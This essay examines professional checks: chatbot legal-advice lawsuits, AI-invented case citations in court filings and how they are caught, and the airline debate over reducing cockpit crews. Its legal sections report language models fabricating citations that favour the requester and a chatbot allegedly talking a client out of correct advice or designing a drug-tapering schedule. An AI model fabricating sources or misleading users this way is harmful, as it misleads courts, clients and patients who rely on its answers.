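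Nippon Life's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a settlement and abusing the legal process. If the account is accurate, a chatbot persuaded a client to reject correct advice, which is the harm licensing is meant to prevent. But Nippon Life is the client's opponent and wants compensation for its own legal costs.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is the company, which is responsible for its product. Kalish notes that Nippon relied on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals,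 although the 1917 ban on corporations looks like a better fit. The case was still pending in October.

The parents of a woman with epilepsy have brought a similar suit against OpenAI in California over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. An expert can judge whether that schedule was dangerous without deciding whether a chatbot needs a licence.

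### The New York bill

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, including lawyers and doctors. Its sponsor argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill* (Gonzalez, 2026) that chatbots should meet the same standard as people, who face criminal charges if they pose as a doctor and make someone ill.

The New York bill would cover more than chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. It would ban "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals, according to the law firm Dechert, so a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer could still break it. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) criticises the bill on this ground and calls its liability rules vague. Companies could not escape liability by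 telling users that the chatbot is not human, according to Mondaq's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*.

The bill is closer than a licensing rule to a test of harm, because users could sue only over damage. A tenant who got correct advice would have nothing to claim. But a company would pay damages for its chatbot's bad answers and earn almost nothing extra for good ones, so its safest course would be to refuse legal and medical questions. People with no other source of advice would lose the most. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no action on the bill after it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

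### What courts and bars now propose

Utah's Supreme Court is leaning the other way. Its *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (March 2026) record that the court seemed interested in exempting some AI from the unlicensed-practice rules and open to using disclaimers. That would be close to what Texas did in 1999 and would have the same weakness unless the court also required someone to check the advice. Utah's sandbox ends in autumn 2027, so the court has to decide by then what will replace it.

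In a white paper, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) urges state bars and supreme courts to lead the change while they still can, citing their knowledge of legal practice. The same bodies wrote and enforced the rules that the change would loosen. Some states are loosening the rules for people first. According to the interim report to Utah's court, Alaska and Arizona let trained nonlawyers attached to legal-aid organisations advise on debt, much as Upsolve hoped to do in New York. Allensworth expects AI to force change, and told Marketplace that much of what once counted as practising law will stop needing a licence.

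In 2025, England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield AI, a firm built around AI that helps businesses recover small debts, and the firm has since won in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). One win is weak evidence of quality, and the conditions of approval are more informative. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's work, and the regulator barred the software from proposing case law because language models are prone to inventing it.

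## Invented citations in court filings and who caught them

Since 2023, licensed lawyers have filed hundreds of briefs citing court decisions that do not exist, because they used AI software and did not check what it wrote. Licensing is supposed to keep incompetent work away from clients, but it did not stop these lawyers, who had adopted the software rather than resisted it. Opposing lawyers and judges caught the fake citations, mostly by looking for the cases and failing to find them.

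### Why a language model invents cases

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns from its training text. American case citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume, abbreviated title of the law reports, page, court and year. A model that has learned this pattern can produce a new citation that looks right, and nothing in the prediction itself checks whether the case exists. ChatGPT produced "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" this way, citing page 1339 of a real volume, where an unrelated decision by another court appears.

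The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that invented citations often favour the person who asked. If a lawyer asks for cases supporting a position that no court has taken, a list of supportive cases still looks like the most natural answer. Legal research products reduce the problem by searching a database of real decisions first, but the model can still misstate what the search found.

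### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because, he said, a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability with a two-year time limit. The judge's opinion, Castel's *Mata v. Avianca*, sets out what happened next:

1. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he had never used before.
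2. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style and had not looked up any of the cases.
3. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it.
4. Judge Kevin Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine.
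5. LoDuca filed what he had for eight of them. ChatGPT had made up six, and Castel described the legal analysis in one as "gibberish".
6. Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. On 25 May the lawyers finally admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

In June, Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they failed to check the citations and because of what they told him afterwards. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

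Schwartz had looked for the Varghese decision, failed to find it, and assumed it was hard to obtain, which is a clear case of automation bias. LoDuca reviewed the brief but checked only its grammar. Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks because they had to read the cited cases to answer the brief.

### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The cases come from dozens of countries, though coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate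 count by a British barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American cases in the database on 10 October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A law licence is therefore not enough to prevent invented citations, but nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI, so these figures cannot show whether lawyers file them less often than other people.

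Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind such filings in 114 American cases and found that 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer and half were one-person practices. She thinks overwork and limited support explain much of this. But small firms also dominate the profession, so some of the pattern would appear even if lawyers at larger firms were just as careless.

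Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. They are probably a small share of all filings, but the database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed.

### Who noticed

The database does not record who spotted each error, so the split between opponents and judges is unknown, though individual cases show that both catch them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in a motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the country, and alerted that firm. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed the motion and reported the errors to the court.

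Opposing lawyers also miss invented cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) reports that in Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal, the other side learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them. In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago criticised a lawyer for copying non-existent cases from an earlier brief and faulted the opposing lawyer for missing them, according to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026).

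Sometimes nobody notices until an appeal. In another California case, a man named Torres sued his former partner for shared custody of their dog. The partner's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. Torres's own lawyer put them into a draft order without checking them, and the trial judge adopted it. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but it refused to help Torres because his lawyer had written the order. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which a trial court also took bogus citations from a lawyer's draft. Busy judges often rely on such drafts and have little reason to check the citations when they trust both lawyers.

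Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. That October both judges told Senator Charles Grassley that someone on their staff had used AI to draft the order, which was issued before the usual review. The lawyers who pointed out the errors had lost, so they had a strong reason to read the orders closely.

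References in scientific papers, like citations in court filings, are public and fairly easy to look up, but no opponent is checking them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers in four large collections contained at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and that moderators and journals caught only a fraction. It therefore does not seem to be enough that references are easy to check unless somebody also gains from finding the errors. Courts may also be catching only a fraction, but in a lawsuit at least one reader is usually looking for weaknesses.

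### Orders, guidance and fines

In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against conventional sources. Other judges issued their own standing orders, some of which required only that lawyers disclose AI use. That November the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a certificate with every brief. It dropped the proposal in 2024 and reminded lawyers that existing rules made them responsible for accuracy.

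The court had a point, since LoDuca had sworn that his brief was true without reading any of the cases it cited, and he would probably have signed a certificate just as easily. A certificate might still have helped Schwartz, who said he did not know ChatGPT could make up a case.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. It says the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, so a busy lawyer has no definite rule to follow.

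Courts have also imposed larger penalties. A lawyer in the Noland case had to pay $10,000. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered the fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The largest American total in Vaquill's count is about $110,000, in an Oregon case. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

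The typical penalty is much smaller. Only 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases have a dollar figure, and the median is $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that lawyers who admitted the error promptly suffered serious consequences much less often. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct a mistake quickly once somebody has found it, but does less to make them check their citations before filing.

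The payments to opponents may matter more than the fines, because they give the other side a financial reason to look for invented citations. Courts have also begun to withhold these payments from opponents who do not report invented cases. In Noland, this was one reason the court refused to award the other side its legal fees.

### Whether any of it worked

The number of cases grew steeply for more than two years after the Mata fine, while courts issued standing orders and bars issued guidance, and then began to fall. Charlotin counts 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Some of this fall will disappear as he adds older decisions. Of the 150 cases he added between 10 October and 23 November, at least 33 dated from before October. But the third quarter would need 86 more cases to match the first.

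Lawyers' use of AI probably rose in the meantime, so the error rate has probably fallen more than the count. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI tools. The split between lawyers and people without lawyers supports this view, at least weakly. Fines, suspensions and bar guidance are aimed mainly at lawyers, so if they deserved most of the credit, the lawyers' share of cases should have dropped. Lawyers made up about 42% of the American cases involving either group in October 2025, and about 39% of those added over the next year. The share barely changed, though people without lawyers may have taken up AI at a different speed.

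The evidence that better tools reduce invented citations is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share naming a non-existent case, or the wrong case for the reference, fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the experiment does not cover the models people used while the count was falling.

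None of these counts separates courts with standing orders from courts without them. Comparing the two groups, after adjusting for the number of filings each court receives, would show whether the orders have any effect.

### Tests of legal research tools

Some lawyers thought they were safe because they used products made for the profession. Stanford researchers tested makers' claims that such products avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters erred between 17% and 33% of the time, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The study counted answers that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them, so few of these errors were invented cases. The companies have since updated their products, so the figures are out of date. Charlotin also tracked the makers' advertising and found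 that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

AI software sold to lawyers still turns up in these cases. Vaquill found a named AI tool in 117 of the lawyers' cases, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved such software. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers.

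More recently, researchers have tested whether AI can catch these errors. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022 and planted five kinds of mistake in them: non-existent cases, wrong names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They had AI agents check the citations by searching legal databases and the web. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that a GPT-5 agent found every non-existent case and 97% of the wrong names. The agent did worst on page numbers, partly because free databases often leave them out.

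An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms. It found 63% of the planted errors, and 76% of its warnings were right. But the researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the citations. If only 5% were bad in ordinary briefs, the same agent would flag about 31 bad citations and 61 sound ones in every 1,000, so about a third of its warnings would be right. That would be tolerable in citation checking, because dismissing a false alarm usually takes a quick search, whereas a nurse could lose close to an hour to a false sepsis alert. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the old briefs had missed.

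### What an opponent's check misses

Looking up a citation shows that a case exists, but checking that it says what the brief claims requires reading the decision. That takes longer, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what the decision means. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation from February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Part of the fall in Charlotin's count may therefore be a shift towards errors that are harder to catch.

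The check also fails when the opposing party does not respond or cannot afford to look up the citations. Many New York debt suits go unanswered, so no opponent reads the cases the creditor cites. A defendant who responds without a lawyer may have no access to a commercial database, where a single search can cost up to $100. Canada has a free database of decisions from all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal treated checking a citation as a simple search anyone could do. American courts cannot assume that everyone is able to check, which is a good argument for making their decisions free to read.

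Much legal advice never reaches a court, so no opponent checks it. The invented cases in the dog dispute first appeared in a private letter refusing shared custody. If Torres had believed the letter and given up, no judge would have seen the invented cases.

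## Airline cockpits, from three crew to two and from two to one

The two pilots in an airliner check each other's work. Aircraft makers have twice wanted to remove a crew member from the cockpit, and pilots' unions have resisted both times with nearly the same argument. In 1981 the US Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argued that new jets needed a crew of three, but a presidential task force concluded that two were enough. ALPA and its counterparts abroad now oppose a plan to leave one pilot at the controls for two hours or more while the other sleeps. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody could yet show the plan to be as safe as current practice.

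### The flight engineer's job

In a typical large airliner of the 1960s, a flight engineer sat at a panel behind the two pilots. The engineer balanced fuel between tanks, ran the electrical, hydraulic and cabin-pressure systems, watched the engines, and helped with the checklist when something failed. Some airlines gave the job to a third pilot, so members of both the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the Flight Engineers' International Association stood to lose work.

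Automation gradually took over the flight engineer's panel as aircraft systems came to regulate themselves. By 1980 manufacturers were designing cockpits in which computers displayed faults to the pilots on screens. Jets with two-person crews had entered American service in the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they accounted for 42% of scheduled passenger departures. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified another two-crew jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80.

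*The third man* (Komons, 1987), a history published by the FAA, dates the start of the dispute over crew size to 1947. ALPA objected strongly to the DC-9-80 decision. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later President Reagan appointed a task force and gave it 120 days to report.

### The task force of 1981

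The task force's three members published their findings in July as the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). John McLucas, the chairman, had run the FAA in the 1970s, so he was reviewing a decision by his old agency. Fred Drinkwater came from NASA, and Howard Leaf was an Air Force general. The three held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, tried a simulator of the planned Boeing 767, and borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force to review the data.

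Supporters of a third crew member argued that the extra person added a margin of safety by spotting other aircraft, sharing the work when it piled up, and helping if a pilot fell ill. Most did not claim that two-person jets were unsafe. Supporters also said that automated systems were less reliable than makers claimed and often added to the crew's work, a worry that the Boeing 737 MAX later revived. Makers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do gets bored and distracts the pilots.

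Each side had studies in its favour. Boeing reviewed the accident record and found two-person jets safer. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines redid the comparison using the causes official investigators had assigned to each crash, and found lower accident rates for three-person crews. The result depended on which accidents the analyst blamed on the crew. A 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA, based on observations by Boeing 737 pilots, found that the third crew member noticed more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot. ALPA also counted incident reports crews had sent to NASA, and found more altitude and clearance errors with two-person crews. But crews file such reports voluntarily, so some of the difference may come from who chose to report.

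McLucas and colleagues then assembled their own data without removing any accidents. They concluded that aircraft with two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as those with three. They agreed unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They thought the same could be true of three planned aircraft, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

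The unions had more success with their specific objections to the FAA's tests than with their demand for a third seat. They had complained that the FAA measured mental workload badly, relied on test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots, left out the worst cases, and did not compare crews of two and three in simulators that reproduce a whole flight. The task force found that the tests had met the standard of the time, but it recommended adding airline pilots to certification teams, improving the workload ratings, testing combinations of failures, and studying crews in full-flight simulators.

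The task force had "no doubt" that the safety concerns were genuine. One of its reasons was that pilots would not want to impose needless costs that might ruin their airlines. This is a weak argument, because an extra job on every aircraft benefits a union's members long before it bankrupts an airline, and no airline is at a disadvantage if all of them bear the cost. The interviews are better evidence that the concerns were genuine. Pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots who flew in twos tended to see no difference. Both groups belonged to the same profession, so the split suggests that habit as well as money shaped their views. ALPA also conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

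### Accident rates since the engineer left

Airline accident rates were already falling as two-person jets multiplied, and they kept falling for decades after 1981, when two-person cockpits became standard. If flight engineers had been preventing many accidents, the accident record should show some effect of removing them. A small effect could easily have been hidden, because two-person cockpits also had better warning systems and more reliable equipment, and airlines improved crew training over the same period. McLucas and colleagues declined to attribute the earlier fall in accidents to the spread of two-person jets.

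A clean comparison would need the same aircraft flown with both crew sizes. In 1981 two airlines still flew the 737 with three people, but accidents were too rare to show which crew size was safer. Even a full year of national data was not enough. American carriers had no fatal accident in more than four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980, about 1.7 million of them with two-person crews. By the rule of three that applied to the Sedasys trial, the true fatal accident rate could still have been as high as one in 570,000 flights for two-person crews and one in 770,000 for three-person crews.

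A third crew member would have been expensive, because it would have made each cockpit crew 50% larger. If the task force had agreed with ALPA, airlines and their passengers would probably have paid for that extra person for years, for a benefit too small to see in the accident record.

### The plan for one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. In Britain the requirement is in legislation, as *Single-pilot airline operations* points out, so the regulator could not drop it by changing its own rulebook. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns to sleep while two pilots stay at the controls. The 1981 task force advised that two pilots were enough for large long-range aircraft, on condition that airlines provided relief crews on flights of more than about eight hours.

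Aircraft makers now propose to do without some of those relief pilots. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one rests for 120 to 150 minutes while the other flies alone. Single-pilot operations (SiPO), a more distant idea, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025), Airbus, Dassault and Embraer represented the aircraft industry in the European study's consultation group.

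The *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the case that Airbus and the other makers put to EASA. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They also argue that new systems, supported by new procedures and training, would detect a pilot who had collapsed, hold the aircraft steady and wake the other pilot.

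One pilot flying alone during cruise is also already common. European guidance lets a tired pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up, while the other pilot flies. Hilditch (2020) followed 44 pilots at one long-haul airline and found that they took such naps on 110 of 239 flights (46%). But these naps are meant for unexpected tiredness, the napping pilot stays within reach, and the other pilot flies alone for only about a third as long as eMCO would allow.

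The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report saying that the motive for smaller crews is often economic, either to cut the cost of pilots or because airlines struggle to find enough of them. If two pilots could make a flight that now needs three, the airline would save a third of the pilots' time on it, and the unions would lose the corresponding jobs. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit from eMCO because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Under those limits the longest flights would still need relief pilots, which would remove the main reason for the plan.

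### The unions' case

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) helped found a global coalition against removing pilots from the cockpit, whose slogan is "Safety Starts with Two". ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues in *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* that no automated or remote system can replace two pilots working together. The union also published a white paper against smaller crews, *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), and accuses supporters of single-pilot flights of risking safety to save money.

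ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites an FAA and NASA study in which, by the union's account, pilots working alone made more errors, used checklists less and had an unacceptable workload, particularly in bad weather or an emergency. This is stronger evidence against single-pilot flights than against eMCO, in which the pilot can wake a colleague.

The slogan also marks a change in ALPA's position. In 1981 the union argued that two people were too few for the new jets, and it now defends two as the standard. Its present position implies that its earlier warning was wrong, or at least out of date, which is a reason to discount its new warning a little. But EASA did not have to judge the new warning by the union's record, because it could commission a test.

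### Twenty-five situations with one pilot asleep

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, the German Aerospace Centre ran the simulator experiments with it, and the European Union paid. The researchers asked whether eMCO could reach an equivalent level of safety. This is aviation's test for a new way of operating, which must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. They listed 25 situations, from routine radio calls to a hijacking, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. Several of the problems they found are easy to picture:

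- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.
- **A pilot who is taken ill.** In a 1971 simulator study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacity. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes instead, the average wait would be about seven and a half minutes, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.
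- **Going to the toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits, but a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes.
- **A violent passenger.** If the rest area is outside the cockpit, the passenger could stop the resting pilot from getting back in.

For many other situations, the answer depended on the systems meant to support the crew. The researchers wrote repeatedly that they could not estimate how well these systems would work because the makers had not provided details.

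### Waking up, and staying awake alone

Two simulator experiments covered what happens when pilots have to come back together in a hurry.

| | Airbus A320 simulator | Airbus A350 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10, in 5 crews | 18, in 9 crews |
| Who rested | First officer, asleep in the cockpit seat | Usually the captain, awake outside the simulator |
| What went wrong | Destination closed, then an engine fire | A passenger's heart attack; failure of two hydraulic systems |
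| Main subject | Sleep, fatigue and boredom | Workload and decisions |
| Crews with two pilots on duty throughout | None | None |

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the A320 experiment. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The simulated flight began at 6 a.m., and the first officer went to sleep half an hour later. In three crews, the captain had to wake him after 67 minutes because the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the full two and a half hours, and the same fire broke out 40 minutes later, when he was fully awake.

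The crews with a newly woken first officer dealt with the fire almost as fast as the others. They pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. The fire warning took longer to clear (6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3), mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes. The researchers do not count clearing the warning as an urgent step.

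These results are mildly encouraging for the makers, but the pilots were woken from light sleep, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. One of the three woken pilots decided that he was not fit to act, and his captain did both jobs. Three crews are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. The two who flew the whole period alone rated their sleepiness at an average of 8.5 out of 9 after 90 minutes. All the pilots had arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average, and the captains could not have coffee or food during the flight. There was no crew flying normally for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the tiredness came from being alone. One captain suggested that, in an emergency, an exhausted pilot at the controls might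 be a bigger problem than a groggy one who had just woken up.

### Deciding alone

The A350 simulator experiment in Munich in September 2024 tested decisions more than alertness. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one scenario in which a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack, and another in which the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems, one after the other, over the North Atlantic. The resting pilot waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and returned about two minutes after being called.

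Most pilots coped well alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand was 3.0 in the medical emergency and 7.9 in the hydraulic failure, where two of the nine pilots gave the maximum and two gave zero. The screens made the failures easy to understand. They list the faults and the steps to take, which is much of what the flight engineer once did. Returning pilots rated their grasp of the situation at least as highly as the pilots who had never left. Some pilots said the A350 made the job easy and that older aircraft would have been much harder.

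Lone pilots had trouble choosing where to land. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to rejoin, and in four of those eight the crew later changed it. One of these first officers headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and the crew found the mistake only when the captain joined the discussion. In another crew, the returning captain also chose Lisbon at first and missed the notice about it. A pilot can make this mistake with or without a colleague, but a lone pilot has nobody to catch it. Another lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off a second warning.

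The researchers had told returning pilots to take no action or decision for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. In 11 of the 18 runs the returning pilot broke the rule, and several called it artificial. Keeping to the rule was also risky. One first officer flew on towards Iceland while he waited for his captain, despite a red warning on the screen to land as soon as possible, and Britain's airports became steadily harder to reach. In a real emergency, fear would probably make the rule harder to enforce than it was in the experiment, but grogginess would probably make it easier, because these captains had not actually been asleep.

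A lone pilot also has to decide when to end a colleague's rest. In the medical emergency, four of the nine called the other pilot after the cabin's first or second message, while the other five waited until the heart attack. Those who called earlier tended to have a lower workload. Pilots said that in real life they would worry about waking a captain unnecessarily, especially if the airline had planned the flight around that rest, because cutting it short could leave the crew without enough legal working hours to reach the destination.

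### When the pilot at the controls falls ill

The strongest evidence for a second pilot comes from real flights. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from the 1980s. On scheduled airlines, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The charter figures exaggerate how often such events are fatal, because they come from accident records, which would not include a lone pilot who recovered in time. The airline figures do not have this problem.

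Less dramatic lapses are much more common. In a survey of European pilots, the 4,161 who gave information on incapacity had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average. At that rate, a lapse would occur in about one in every 200 periods when a pilot is alone for two and a half hours. The survey relied on memory, did not define "subtle", and probably includes ordinary tiredness. The pilots also had an interest in showing that they need each other. On the other hand, the survey counts only the lapses that somebody noticed.

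Under eMCO a second pilot is still on board, so if the pilot flying became incapacitated, the outcome would depend on how quickly the other was woken. The researchers found no device that detects incapacity as reliably as a colleague does. Eye trackers may fail in difficult light or with sunglasses, and a system that watches for strange inputs is of little use in cruise, when a pilot may make no inputs for long periods. The researchers ruled out electrodes and similar sensors because pilots would not accept them. Pilots' preferences therefore limit how manufacturers could meet the safety test.

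### What the study concluded

Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research and taking current cockpit design as the reference, equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five areas of concern: fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking, physiological needs and detecting incapacity.

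Neither sentence means that eMCO is unsafe, and the study does not prove that having one pilot in cruise is dangerous. The researchers had two small experiments with no normal crews for comparison, and the makers had not shown them the new systems. The study contains no evidence against a good incapacity detector.

The study also found that existing devices detect incapacity more slowly and less accurately than a colleague does, and that nobody had identified a technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking. These findings are evidence against introducing eMCO in today's cockpits, and EASA has said that the cockpit would have to change first. The evidence on sleep inertia and fatigue is more limited and could still favour either side.

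### Why the two disputes ended differently

Computers could do the flight engineer's main tasks, such as balancing fuel and regulating cabin pressure, and engineers can measure how often those computers fail. In cruise, much of the second pilot's value lies in watching the other pilot, questioning their decisions and taking over if necessary. Equipment that replaced the second pilot would have to judge a person, which is much harder.

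The flight engineer was a check on the pilots too, as the United Air Lines study suggested, but there was still a second pilot after the engineer left. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a pilot makes 100 mistakes and that each colleague independently catches 80% of them:

- With two colleagues, 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 mistakes get through.
- With one colleague, 100 × 0.2 = 20 get through.
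- With none, all 100 get through, apart from those the pilot notices alone.

Removing each colleague in turn multiplies the uncaught mistakes by five, so the first removal adds 16 and the second adds 80. In practice colleagues miss many of the same things, so removing the engineer probably added fewer than 16, which fits the accident record. A sleeping pilot will also catch some mistakes after waking if there is still time, as the captain did with Lisbon.

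The two groups of experts also placed the burden of proof on different sides. American rules already required a maker to show that its proposed crew was sufficient, and the FAA had accepted McDonnell Douglas's tests. The task force then asked whether adding a third person was justified, so in practice the unions had to show what that person contributed. In the European study, the proposers had to show that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. When the evidence is this thin, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. If EASA had asked the unions to prove that eMCO was dangerous, 14 crews in simulators would not have been enough to prove that either.

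The makers of two-person jets could probably have met the European test in 1981, because they could cite some 15 years of airline service. No airline has such a record with eMCO, and a trial could not quickly produce one. Showing from experience alone that the fatal accident rate was below one in five million flights would take about 15 million eMCO flights without a fatal accident. The proof therefore has to come from equipment tests and larger simulator experiments, which is why the missing system details matter so much.

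### After the study

EASA has shifted its rulemaking to what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", in which two pilots remain on duty while systems reduce their workload and monitor their alertness. It will consider smaller crews only if those systems first prove effective in normal flights. This order is sensible because researchers can run a detector while a second pilot is present and count what each misses. Hospitals can test a sepsis model in the same way, by first running it without showing staff its alerts.

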